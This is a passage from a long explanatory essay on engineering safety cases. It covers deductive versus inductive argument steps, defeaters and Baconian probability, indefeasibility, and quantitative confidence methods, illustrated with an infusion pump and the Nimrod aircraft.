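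The range of background beliefs also has to change when the design does. Chen describes an aircraft with three computers, each of which can take over from another. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a flight and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If the failures come from a bug in their shared operating system, the chance of losing all three is still one in a thousand. Giving each computer different software makes it less likely that one bug will stop all three, but it also creates new ways for the computers to interact badly with the rest of the aircraft. A list of background beliefs written before the change would not cover these interactions.

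Chen's answer is partial because people can agree on too narrow a range. A regulator and a manufacturer who both relied on the American guidance about pilots' response times would have shared a standard and still missed the problem with the 737 MAX. Chen also warns that regulations are not always comprehensive, and that consumers who expect them to cover more than they do may become falsely confident. Contextualism can explain how John and Jeanine both speak truly about what they know, but whether the car's brakes work doesn't depend on either of their standards.

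### Whether to give up the word

McCardel and colleagues don't use the word "evidence" in any of their rewritten arguments, and they end by hoping that it may "rest in peace". One advantage of avoiding the word is that authors have to endorse their conclusions openly. An assessor can dispute the word "likely" in front of a conclusion more easily than a judgment the author only implied.

But the word "evidence" also marks a useful distinction. In the pump example, X comes from two weeks of testing, while the belief that people request safe doses might come only from optimism. The two look alike when written out as premises. By calling only the first one evidence, engineers roughly signal that someone has checked it.

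Judging quality raises a similar difficulty. Nair and colleagues have assessors judge how trustworthy an item of evidence is by asking how people produced it, how competent and independent those people were, and which tools they used. Someone who has only the statement "all 400 doses were within 5%" can't answer these questions, because they are about a report and its history.

If engineers consistently record where each premise comes from, they can keep the distinction and lose little by giving up the word "evidence". In FAN, an author can attach a reference to a document, and Holloway and Wasson want assessors to check that the reference leads to the current version. Without such a record, dropping the word would make engineers' assumptions clearer but make it harder to see what they had tested.

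### A method without a trial

McCardel and colleagues use examples to show that an appeal to evidence can be written out with their method. They do not test the method on real assessors, so they do not show that it leads to better decisions. Holloway knows of at least five organisations that use FAN internally, but their work is proprietary, and they could be using the notation without following the four steps.

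A trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant several faults in a realistic safety case and give it to two groups of experienced assessors, with the same amount of time for each. One group would follow the four steps and the other would review the case as usual. The researchers would count how many planted faults each group found and how often it objected to something sound. Some of the faults should be unstated assumptions, since the imagined opponent is supposed to expose those.

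## Whether evidence should guarantee a claim or only support it

McCardel and colleagues end their rewritten arguments with "likely" or "very likely", because all the premises could be true and the conclusion still false. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised Assurance 2.0, think the steps between claims in a safety case should rule out that possibility.

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Safety engineers often call an argument "inductive" if its premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. Validity alone doesn't prove a conclusion, because a valid argument can start from a false premise.

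### One argument written both ways

A developer could use the infusion pump's dosing tests in this non-deductive argument:

- In all 400 bench tests, the pump delivered within 5% of the requested dose.
- The tests covered the settings and conditions of routine use.
- The testers used the hardware and software that the company sells.
- Therefore, very likely, the pumps on sale always deliver within 5% of the requested dose in routine use.

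An opponent could accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion, because 400 tests can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault spoiled one dose in 10,000 at random, the pump would have about a 96% chance of passing every test.

To make the argument deductive, the developer could delete "very likely" and add a fourth premise:

- If the other three premises are true, the pumps on sale always deliver within 5% of the requested dose in routine use.

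The conclusion now follows. But the rare fault is as possible as before, and if the pump has one, the fourth premise is false.

McCardel and colleagues reject this kind of premise as too strong. Adding it amounts to assuming that the argument has no counterexample, which is what the opponent doubts. They conclude that an appeal to evidence isn't persuasive if it needs such an assumption. The deductive version also drops the words "very likely", so readers lose the warning about the gap and have to find the weakness in a long premise that mostly repeats the others. McCardel and colleagues think philosophers' usual practice of rewriting arguments in deductive form suits mathematics better than engineering.

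The objection to this premise is convincing. However, an assessor can learn from "very likely" only that there is a gap somewhere. The developer might have been thinking of rare faults or of something else.

### The case for deductive steps

Assurance 2.0 follows an approach called Natural Language Deductivism (NLD), which treats an argument in ordinary language as an attempt at a valid proof. Because the premises are plausible rather than certain, the conclusion is only plausible too. Govier, a critic of the approach, coined the name as a pejorative, objecting that people don't really argue this way. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are concerned with safety cases, not argument in general, and they "adopt the label NLD with pride".

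*Assurance 2.0* argues for deductive steps mainly because a gap in the reasoning can conceal a safety flaw. It holds that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim above them, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing.

At the top of the pump's safety case, for example, the step from the two risks, hypoglycaemia and hyperglycaemia, to the claim that the pump is adequately safe isn't deductive, because the list of hazards may be incomplete. To make it deductive, the developer has to add what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim, which states that the list includes every credible hazard and that the argument covers the hazards in combination as well as individually. The side-claim needs its own evidence, for instance that competent people diligently carried out a well-accepted kind of hazard analysis.

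The developer could have closed the same gap with the premise "if the design addresses these two risks, the pump is adequately safe", but then a reviewer would have nothing specific to investigate. The side-claim is about the hazards themselves, so one report of an allergic reaction could disprove it.

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives other examples of steps that need a side-claim. Showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe, because safe parts can combine dangerously, as the Nimrod's valve and hot-air duct did. Some properties do carry over from the parts to the whole under stated conditions. If a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2, it will meet the limit provided that the mechanism connecting them adds no more than one millisecond.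 A developer who wrote only that the system would "very likely" respond in time might never have checked that mechanism's delay.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* allows inductive steps while a design is still developing, and suggests marking each one with a side-claim that reads "something missing here". No evidence supports the side-claim, so it remains as a reminder. In a finished case, an inductive step is acceptable only if a deductive one seems impossible, and the developer has to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

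### How much disagreement is left

The two camps agree that, in the lowest part of the argument, evidence can support a claim but not prove it. Rushby writes that "we cannot expect" proof here, because the relation between evidence and claim isn't one of logic. Assessors instead judge the evidence by its weight, meaning how well it discriminates between the claim and its negation. If the weight passes some threshold, they accept the claim as a premise for the rest of the argument. *Assurance 2.0* refers at one point to an argument that the evidence guarantees a claim, but "guarantees" is too strong, because the method it then describes is a judgement of weight.

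In this style, the pump's argument has two steps:

- **Evidence step:** the test results, with records of the settings and of the scale's accuracy, support the claim that the tested design delivers within 5% of the requested dose in routine use.
- **Reasoning step:** the tested design delivers within 5%, and the pumps on sale have that design, so the pumps on sale deliver within 5%.

The rare fault is now a weakness of the evidence step, which nobody expects to be deductive. The reasoning step should be deductive but isn't yet, because the factory might build some pumps badly. To make it deductive, the developer has to add the premise that manufacturing faults do not affect the dose. The non-deductive version of the argument needed this premise too, but the words "very likely" made it easy to overlook.

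Every example McCardel and colleagues work through starts from something a developer might cite as evidence, such as a completed hazard assessment. Much of their objection is therefore to making the step from evidence to claim deductive, which Bloomfield and Rushby don't require either.

Some disagreement remains over where the evidence step ends. In the later version of their method, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the move from a measured claim, such as 400 accurate doses, to a useful one, such as accurate dosing in routine use, as a reasoning step. It should therefore be deductive, with a side-claim that the developer has correctly applied a valid theory of testing. But no valid theory could establish from 400 accurate doses that a pump never makes a mistake, so the developer has to weaken the useful claim, perhaps to say that the pump probably makes fewer than a certain number of errors.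 An example about statistical testing in *Assurance 2.0* does this by including both a failure rate and a level of confidence in the claim. The qualifier "likely" is then part of the conclusion instead of preceding it, which changes very little.

They also differ over how to state a claim such as "we have found all the credible hazards". McCardel and colleagues would put "very likely" in front of it, while Bloomfield and Rushby would have the developer state it without qualification and then defend the evidence for it. Neither approach treats the claim as certain, but the choice matters more in a long case. McCardel and colleagues show how to write one step at a time, and an assessor who has read ten "very likely" steps in a row can't easily tell how likely the top claim is. Rushby confines all the uncertainty to the evidence steps, so an assessor at least knows where to look for it, although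 there may be a great many of those steps.

When arguing from one claim to another, developers should aim for a deductive step whenever they can find a side-claim that somebody could investigate. If the only premise that would make the step deductive repeats the whole inference, it is more honest to say that the conclusion is very likely.

### Three kinds of defeater

Whichever form the argument takes, assessors have to look for reasons to doubt it. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or a step of reasoning, and each of these targets has its own kind of defeater. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, illustrate the three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

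| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | The infusion pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin. | A pump gave a patient twice the requested dose. |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is really a bat. | The scale in the dosing tests read low. |
| Undercutting | The inference | Tweety is too young to fly. | The testers never tried the slowest delivery rates. |

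Every premise can be true despite an undercutting defeater. For example, the pump may have delivered all 400 doses accurately even if the testers skipped the slowest rates.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, say that a reviewer who has a doubt should attach it to the relevant part of the diagram. The software then treats the affected claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported until somebody investigates. If the doubt proves correct, the developer has to change the safety case and possibly the system. If it proves mistaken, the original argument stands, and the developer can keep a record of the exchange for later reviewers who have the same worry.

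A doubt that proves correct doesn't usually show that the claim is false. If the scale read low, the dosing tests can't support the claim, but the pump may still dose accurately. The software therefore marks the claim as unsupported rather than false.

The rule makes no allowance for how serious a doubt is. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes defeaters in qualitative methods generally as binary, in that each one either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. Assurance 2.0 addresses this by letting developers accept a doubt as a residual risk if they can show that its likelihood and worst consequences together fall below a threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby add that small doubts can accumulate. For example, if people have to review the warnings that an automatic code checker couldn't settle, ten might be acceptable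 but not 100.

### Counting the doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, build the whole argument from defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. In their method, eliminative argumentation, the developer lists the defeaters and tries to remove each one by argument or evidence, and confidence in the claim grows as they are removed. In their view, a successful test has no value as evidence until somebody explains which doubt it removes.

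One of their examples is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The developer has two items of evidence: experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs of people using the keypad show no errors. Goodenough and colleagues find six specific doubts:

- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- Their review may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
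- There may have been too few trials to reveal an ambiguity.
- The people in the trials may have been unlike the real users.
- The conditions may have been unlike those of real use.

The developer removes the first four doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability. The name comes from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists test a theory by trying to eliminate it. Goodenough and colleagues stress that 4|6 is neither a fraction nor the chance that the claim is true. They also say that the number of doubts left matters more than the total, because it shows where work remains.

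Suppose a reviewer lists ten doubts about the pump's dosing tests. Nine are remote possibilities, such as a random memory error in the word processor that changed a figure in the report. The tenth is that the testers used the wrong version of the software. One developer rules out the nine remote doubts but can't say which version the testers used, and so scores 9|10. Another proves that the testers used the right version but ignores the other doubts, and so scores 1|10. The second developer has a much stronger case despite the lower score. Counting only the remaining doubts also wrongly favors the first developer, who has one left while the second has nine.

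The memory error and the wrong version come from Graydon's *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016), which uses them to show that defeaters differ too much in importance to count as equal units. Goodenough and colleagues had anticipated this problem and argued, as Graydon reports, that developers would not pad a list with trivial doubts to look more confident, just as they would not pad a list of hazards. But honest analysts can also count differently. In an example from Goodenough and colleagues, the same gap in test coverage gives either 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how the analyst divides up the program. They concluded that such scores can't be compared directly.

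The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised the notation, had avoided the problem by putting the tests in order. He used the example of von Frisch, who trained bees to find sugar on blue card to learn whether they could tell colours apart. The bees might have been finding the sugar by its smell or shape, so von Frisch varied those too. In Cohen's scheme, scientists in a field rank such factors by how likely each is to overturn a hypothesis, and every test includes all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that reaches the fourth test has therefore survived the three most important challenges. If the wrong-version doubt came first on the pump's list, the first developer would score 0|10 however many of the other doubts they had settled.

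Cohen's scores are ranks, so nobody can add them up or compare them across lists. They also require an agreed order, and Graydon doubts that safety engineers always have a factual basis for one. He allows that a plain count might be useful if most real defeaters were about equally important, but in 2016 he knew of no study that had tested this.

A developer can keep the list of doubts and drop the score. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, recommends recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do to the argument. The reasons matter most when somebody dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can use them to check whether the dismissal was justified. The first developer would report "we don't know which version of the software we tested", and no assessor would mistake that for a safety case that is nine-tenths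 complete.

### Indefeasibility and the doubts nobody has thought of

The argument works only if the lists of hazards and doubts are both complete or nearly complete. Bloomfield and Rushby make this part of their requirement that a safety case be indefeasible.

Rushby introduces the idea with a story from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, yet most people would say she doesn't know the time. An engineer would say she should have considered whether the clock was working. If she learned that it had stopped, she would no longer be justified in her belief, so the fact that it stopped is a defeater.

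A belief is indefeasible, roughly, if it has no defeaters. Philosophers refined this definition because defeaters can themselves be wrong. Suppose somebody sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, but Tom's mother says he is away and has an identical twin. Her statement casts doubt on what the witness saw, until it turns out that she has dementia and there is no twin. An indefeasible belief therefore only has to be free of defeaters that survive investigation. For safety cases, Rushby asks that there be no new information that would make people withdraw their belief in the case or, "more realistically", none that they can imagine.

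Read literally, this would rule out testing altogether, because any set of tests is incomplete and the next one might fail. Rushby therefore distinguishes two ways evidence can fall short, which a count of doubts treats alike. Having too few tests is an example of what he calls "graduated" defeat. He thinks developers should manage it, and they can do so by running more tests or adding a different kind of evidence, such as an automatic analysis of the code. If the testers used the wrong software, the results have no evidential value. He calls this "noetic" defeat, and developers have to eliminate it.

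The obvious objection is that nobody can list the doubts that nobody has thought of. Rushby replies that developers can treat completeness as a claim and look for evidence about it. For example, a developer can claim that the hazard analysis found all the credible hazards, and defend that claim by pointing to the method, how diligently people applied it and how well it has worked before.

A similar problem arises for scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases part of it, or somebody is hammering one end flat, or any of countless other exceptions applies. Some philosophers conclude that no finite list of conditions could make such a law strictly true. Rushby accepts that a developer can't be certain of having found every condition. He still prefers that the developer commit to a list and say "this is where we make our stand",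 rather than say there may be others, because reviewers then know exactly what to challenge.

This is a good reply to the charge that the standard is impossible to apply, but it doesn't make unknown hazards any less likely. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case would probably have been willing to claim that they had found every hazard. That claim would have helped if a reviewer had asked how they had looked and discovered that they had not consulted the crews. "None that they can imagine" also has the same limit as the imagined opponent in the NASA procedure, because both depend on who is imagining.

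Reviewers could abuse the standard by raising endless far-fetched doubts, and developers could respond by filling the case with unnecessary material. Rushby doesn't expect this in a nearly finished case, because the developer will already have answered most such doubts and can point to the record. Goodenough and colleagues accept a weaker standard. They grant that people can always find more doubts and that developers at some point decide they have dealt with enough, and their method only makes that decision visible.

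Indefeasibility is most realistic for systems whose designers can work through everything that might happen. Rushby thinks this is true of commercial aircraft, partly because their designers make conservative choices to keep them predictable. He thinks indefeasibility is much harder to achieve for a self-driving car, because its software may have learned its behaviour from data in a way nobody can inspect, and it shares busy roads with unpredictable drivers. For such systems, he suggests gathering and judging some of the evidence while they are running.

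## How strongly evidence supports a claim, and whether to put a number on it

In Assurance 2.0, assessors accept a claim once the evidence for it has enough weight. They can measure that weight with methods from probability theory. Some researchers have also tried to calculate how confident an assessor should be in a whole safety case.

The usual starting point is Bayesian, which means treating a probability as a person's degree of confidence and updating it as evidence comes in. The prior, P(c), is the probability someone gives to a claim c before considering an item of evidence e, and the posterior, P(c given e), is the probability afterwards. The evidence supports the claim if P(c given e) is greater than P(c).

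Even one accurate dose from an infusion pump supports the claim that the pump is safe, so an assessor also needs to know how strong the support is.

### Two measures of weight

The measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend in *Assurance 2.0* compare two likelihoods. P(e given c) is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and P(e given not-c) is how probable it would be if the claim were false. I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, measured weight by the logarithm of their ratio:

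log [ P(e given c) / P(e given not-c) ]

A popular alternative, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, divides the difference between the likelihoods by their sum:

[ P(e given c) − P(e given not-c) ] / [ P(e given c) + P(e given not-c) ]

Both measures are zero if the evidence is equally probable whether or not the claim is true, and negative if it counts against the claim. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to read. Good's measure has no limits, but assessors can add up the weights of independent items. Both rank items of evidence in the same order, because both depend only on the ratio of the likelihoods.

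Neither measure includes the prior, so two assessors can disagree about how likely a claim was beforehand and still agree about the weight of a test result. Likelihoods are also often easier to estimate than posteriors. A tester can usually imagine what results a faulty pump would produce, but will find it harder to reason backwards from the results to the fault.

### How a high posterior can hide worthless evidence

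Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a test oracle, the means of judging whether a test has passed, is sound. The evidence is that the oracle performed well when engineers validated it extensively on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed a little since then.

They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an assessor starts out 80% sure that the oracle is sound, and a sound oracle would have done well in the validation 90% of the time. Suppose also that one unsound oracle in three has a fault the validation would have exposed. The other two go wrong only on the new requirements, so they would have done as well as a sound one. An unsound oracle then does well 60% of the time, and the results are:

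- Posterior: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86
- Kemeny-Oppenheim measure: (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.2

The posterior looks respectable, but the evidence is weak. It would be worthless if unsound oracles went wrong only on the new requirements, because then they would do well in the validation just as often as sound ones:

| Situation | Prior | P(e given c) | P(e given not-c) | Posterior | Kemeny-Oppenheim |
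|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The validation would expose some unsound oracles | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.2 |
| It would expose none of them | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0 |
| It would expose nearly all, but the assessor began as a sceptic | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.8 |

An assessor who accepted any claim with a posterior of at least 0.75 would accept the claim in the second row and reject the one in the third. But the second row's 0.80 is just the assessor's prior, unchanged by the evidence, while the third row has by far the best evidence and the lowest posterior.

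Bloomfield and Rushby conclude, without using figures, that the validation has no value unless somebody finds out more about the changed requirements. This seems harsh when the requirements have changed only a little, because the validation still makes some faults less likely. However, their conclusion rests on asking whether we would have seen the same result if the claim were false, which is a good question for any item of evidence. In most cases they don't want assessors to answer it with numbers, and think that "low", "medium" and "high" are enough.

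Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a second example, in which software passes its tests. Their inputs, which they admit were "plucked from the air", make the software about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Passing the tests raises this to 99.49%. By their calculation, though, faulty software would also pass 33% of the time. That figure doesn't fit their own table, where faulty software never has more than a 30% chance of passing, and the inputs they print give about 14%. With either figure, most of the confidence was there before testing, and an assessor who required only 98% confidence could have skipped the tests.

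Weight and posterior are therefore useful at different stages. In the 2025 method, assessors first check that the evidence discriminates well enough to be included in the case, and only then use the posterior as their confidence in the claim.

### Twenty claims at 95%

A safety case needs many claims to be true together. Suppose a pump has 20 hazards and, for each one, an assessor is 95% sure that the designers have dealt with it. How sure should the assessor be that the designers have dealt with all 20?

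If the doubts are independent, the probability that all 20 claims are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the doubts all come from one source, such as a possible bug in the tool that checked every hazard, the claims are true or false together and the probability is 95%. If the doubts never overlap, so that exactly one claim is false but nobody knows which, the probability is zero.

The GSN diagram could look the same in all three situations. GSN has no standard way to record whether two claims would fail for the same reason. Anyone who calculates confidence from the diagram has to add that information or make an assumption about it.

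### Twelve proposals and nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tried to find every published technique and examined twelve. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which probabilities depend on which. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, which lets an assessor divide belief among a claim, its negation and "don't know". The last used weighted averages.

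Most of the inventors had shown only that their technique gave a plausible answer on one example. Graydon and Holloway replied that one such example can't show that a technique is reliable, though a single absurd answer can show that it is sometimes unreliable. They reproduced each inventor's example where they could, then made some of the inputs extreme. They kept the inventors' weights and formulas so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the technique.

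Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. The other three could still be flawed. Two came without a worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had one that didn't suit the purpose.

One counterexample is against a technique by Ayoub, Chang and colleagues. The assessor gives each item of evidence three scores that add up to 1, for how far it is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a mathematical proof shows that the designers have eliminated the hazard, and each proof scores 0.8 for sufficiency. For the last, a fault tree analysis and some tests together score 0.815. Ayoub and colleagues' example gives all hazards equal weight, so the score for the whole argument is an average:

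(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that somebody typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it was meant to. Its score falls to 0.05:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

Ayoub and colleagues accept an argument if its sufficiency is much higher than its uncertainty. The uncertainty here is 0.096, so the argument still passes, even though there is now almost no evidence that one hazard is controlled. The score has hardly changed, and couldn't have changed much more, because each hazard counts for only one twenty-first of the total. In another version, operating records show that hazard 21 has occurred far more often than its limit allows, and the argument scores 0.777.

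The score also depends on how the analyst counts hazards. If the analyst merges the first 19 into one without changing the system or the evidence, the average covers three hazards and falls from 0.765 to about 0.56. Graydon and Holloway report a much lower figure and conclude that the merged argument would fail, but they seem to have divided by 21 instead of three. The corrected drop is smaller and probably would not make the argument fail, but it is still too large when only the way of counting hazards has changed.

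Another technique multiplied its scores, so high or very high confidence about each of 20 hazards became very low confidence about the system. This could be right if the doubts were independent, but not if most of them had the same source. A different technique scored a hazard log using questions about who had compiled it, including whether there was information on their competence. A log compiled by two incompetent engineers could get a very high score because the question only covered whether such information existed, not whether it showed they were competent.

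A third technique, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, was barely sensitive to doubts about whether the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. The Nimrod safety case, which left out the fuel valve, shows how much completeness matters.

Only two of the twelve techniques had been studied empirically. In one study, 31 master's students assessed simple arguments, but the researchers used the students' answers both to calibrate the technique and to check it. In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, though Graydon and Holloway doubted that the experts could know this.

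Even if a technique passed these tests, an assessor would have trouble using its result. Few of the inventors explained what to do with it, so a reader can't tell whether 80% confidence is plenty or far too little to put a system into service.

### Choosing the formula by the reason for the subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby published their reply in December 2025, together with a new method. They had earlier suggested multiplying together the confidence in each subclaim, or adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use, because confidence in the top claim nearly always came out very low, whatever the argument.

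In the new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several subclaims. Two subclaims might give independent reasons to believe the same thing, or cover different situations, or describe steps that each depend on the one before. For example, a pump prevents harm from a blocked tube only if it detects the blockage, then sounds the alarm, and then somebody responds in time. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the formulas to three subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

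| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| They give independent reasons for the same claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |
| The weaker ones add nothing to the strongest | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| They cover separate situations | Average them, weighted here by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Each step depends on the earlier ones | Multiply, using 0.89 and 0.95 for the later steps once the earlier ones have succeeded | 0.761 |
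| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.55 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, although the three starting figures are almost the same in every row. Choosing the right row therefore matters more than deciding whether a subclaim deserves 0.85 or 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rows when the relationship is unclear, and investigating further if the choice makes a significant difference.

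If the argument has a side-claim, such as that the list of hazards is complete, the assessor multiplies the result by the confidence in that claim. This handles the counterexample about incomplete hazard lists well. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, lowering confidence that the list is complete from 99.9% to 85% lowers the total from 89.9% to 76.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% lowers the total to 0.09%.

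Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim works less well in another of their examples. They are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automatic analysis of the code. If the two checks are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then suppose 90% confidence in the side-claim that the checks are diverse and independent enough, and multiply to get about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the second check also succeeded. The formula assigns zero confidence to the case in which the checks overlap, although the tests would still justify 95%. Including that brings the total to at least 99%. The 89.5% figure is harmless as a cautious minimum, but a manager comparing it with 95% might decide that the second check was a waste of money.

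The weighted average also needs care because it doesn't suit every claim. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system with two hazards, where 60% of the risk comes from the first alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the average is 90.5%. This is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system will cope with whichever situation arises. But if the claim is that it will cope with all of them, confidence can't be higher than 80%, because the claims can't all be more likely to hold together than the least likely one is to hold alone.

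### Whether the new method escapes the counterexamples

The counterexample with 21 hazards relied on an average, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are also "not particularly sensitive" to one weak subclaim among many. They argue that this doesn't matter, because nobody should do the calculation until assessors have checked that the argument is logically sound and dealt with the defeaters. An assessor who knew about the faulty proof would not accept the claim that the designers had eliminated hazard 20. The claims that depend on that one would then have no support, and the assessment would stop until somebody fixed the problem.

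This is a sensible way to run an assessment, and it blocks the counterexample. But it does so through the logical check, which an assessor could make without calculating anything. If nobody had noticed that the premises were wrong, the proof would have kept its score of 0.8, and no formula would have corrected it.

The calculation might still help identify claims that assessors accept with less certainty than the others. Bloomfield and Rushby say it will, and that a purely logical assessment cannot express this difference. But if assessors are 95% sure about 20 hazards and only 60% sure about the 21st, the equally weighted average is 93%, compared with 95% if they were equally sure about all of them. Someone who saw only the average would probably miss the 60%, which is obvious in the list of individual figures. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping their older, more pessimistic formulas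 as an extra check, partly because those react strongly to a single weak subclaim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also answer the complaint about how analysts count hazards. In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since arguments of this kind usually divide naturally, and confidence in each smaller part would be different anyway. A better answer is available from their own formula. If the weights reflect each part's share of the risk, the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the one they replaced, and the average stays at 72.5%. Ayoub and colleagues' example used equal weights and didn't explain how to choose others. Weighting by risk requires the assessor to estimate each hazard's share of the risk, which may be as hard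 as estimating confidence.

### What practitioners do

Few engineers seem to use any of these calculations. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, in industries including cars, aviation, defence and railways. They averaged 16 years' experience of assurance. All 19 relied on some form of review, twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists.

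Only two of the 19 participants had used a quantitative method on a real system. Another 13 knew of such methods but had used them only on toy examples or not at all. Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and one had a positive opinion.

Some of their reasons are close to Graydon and Holloway's. Participants didn't know whether the methods worked, and some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others doubted that people could turn what they knew about a process into a figure. One imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. About half said it was hard to interpret results, such as judging whether 0.82 is enough to deploy a system or whether it's worth working to reach 0.87.

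Effort was the most common barrier to assessing confidence by any method. Diemert and colleagues describe a quantitative method that needs four figures for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. An industrial case can have around 500 nodes, so someone would have to choose at least 1,500 figures and a reviewer would have to check them.

Sixteen participants thought assessing confidence should be mandatory or recommended, and 17 had seen it benefit a project. Most used the results to communicate with managers and others, and only six mentioned using them to help decide whether to deploy a system. They also had doubts about their existing practices. One thought the field put too much faith in peer review, and others didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters.

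The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. At least 12 of the 13 critics had never used a quantitative method on a real system, so their opinions are better evidence of distrust than of how the methods perform. The one enthusiast had found it useful to give experts a provisional figure to correct, which they found easier than producing one from nothing. However, experts may correct such a figure too little.

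### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. An assessor would investigate the conflict in the first case and ask for tests in the second. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases with three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Evenly balanced evidence might give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while no evidence gives 0, 0 and 1.

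The numbers can come from expert judgement or from counting observations. The usual rule for counting sets the uncertainty at 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations, so it shrinks as n grows. Eight observations in favour of a claim and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2.

They add to earlier work a single set of rules for passing these numbers up a GSN diagram. Each line in the diagram has its own numbers for how far the lower claim, if true, would justify the upper one, and for what would follow if the lower claim were false. The background beliefs in the NASA procedure would go here. A developer who was certain of a test result would still have to state how strongly it supports the claim above it.

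In a small worked example, Herd and colleagues give every supporting line a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, the top claim has a belief of only 0.86, because each line adds a little uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

When a claim needs all its subclaims to be true, Herd and colleagues use a form of multiplication, so one badly supported hazard lowers the total even if 20 others are well supported. This rule assumes that the evidence for each subclaim is independent. They acknowledge that it often isn't, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or the same AI model, and leave the problem to future work. They also tell assessors to revise the argument until confidence is satisfactory but don't specify how much is enough, so someone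 with a result of 0.74 still can't tell whether it is sufficient, much like the practitioner wondering about 0.82.

### Deciding where to spend the effort

The main warning from NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway is that if nobody knows how reliable an assessment is, expressing it as a number is worse than expressing it in words, because people may trust the number more. They don't accept that the lack of a proven alternative justifies using an unproven technique. They want evidence that different people using a technique get similar results, that equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Similar results between users would not be enough alone, since a technique that always gave the result "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

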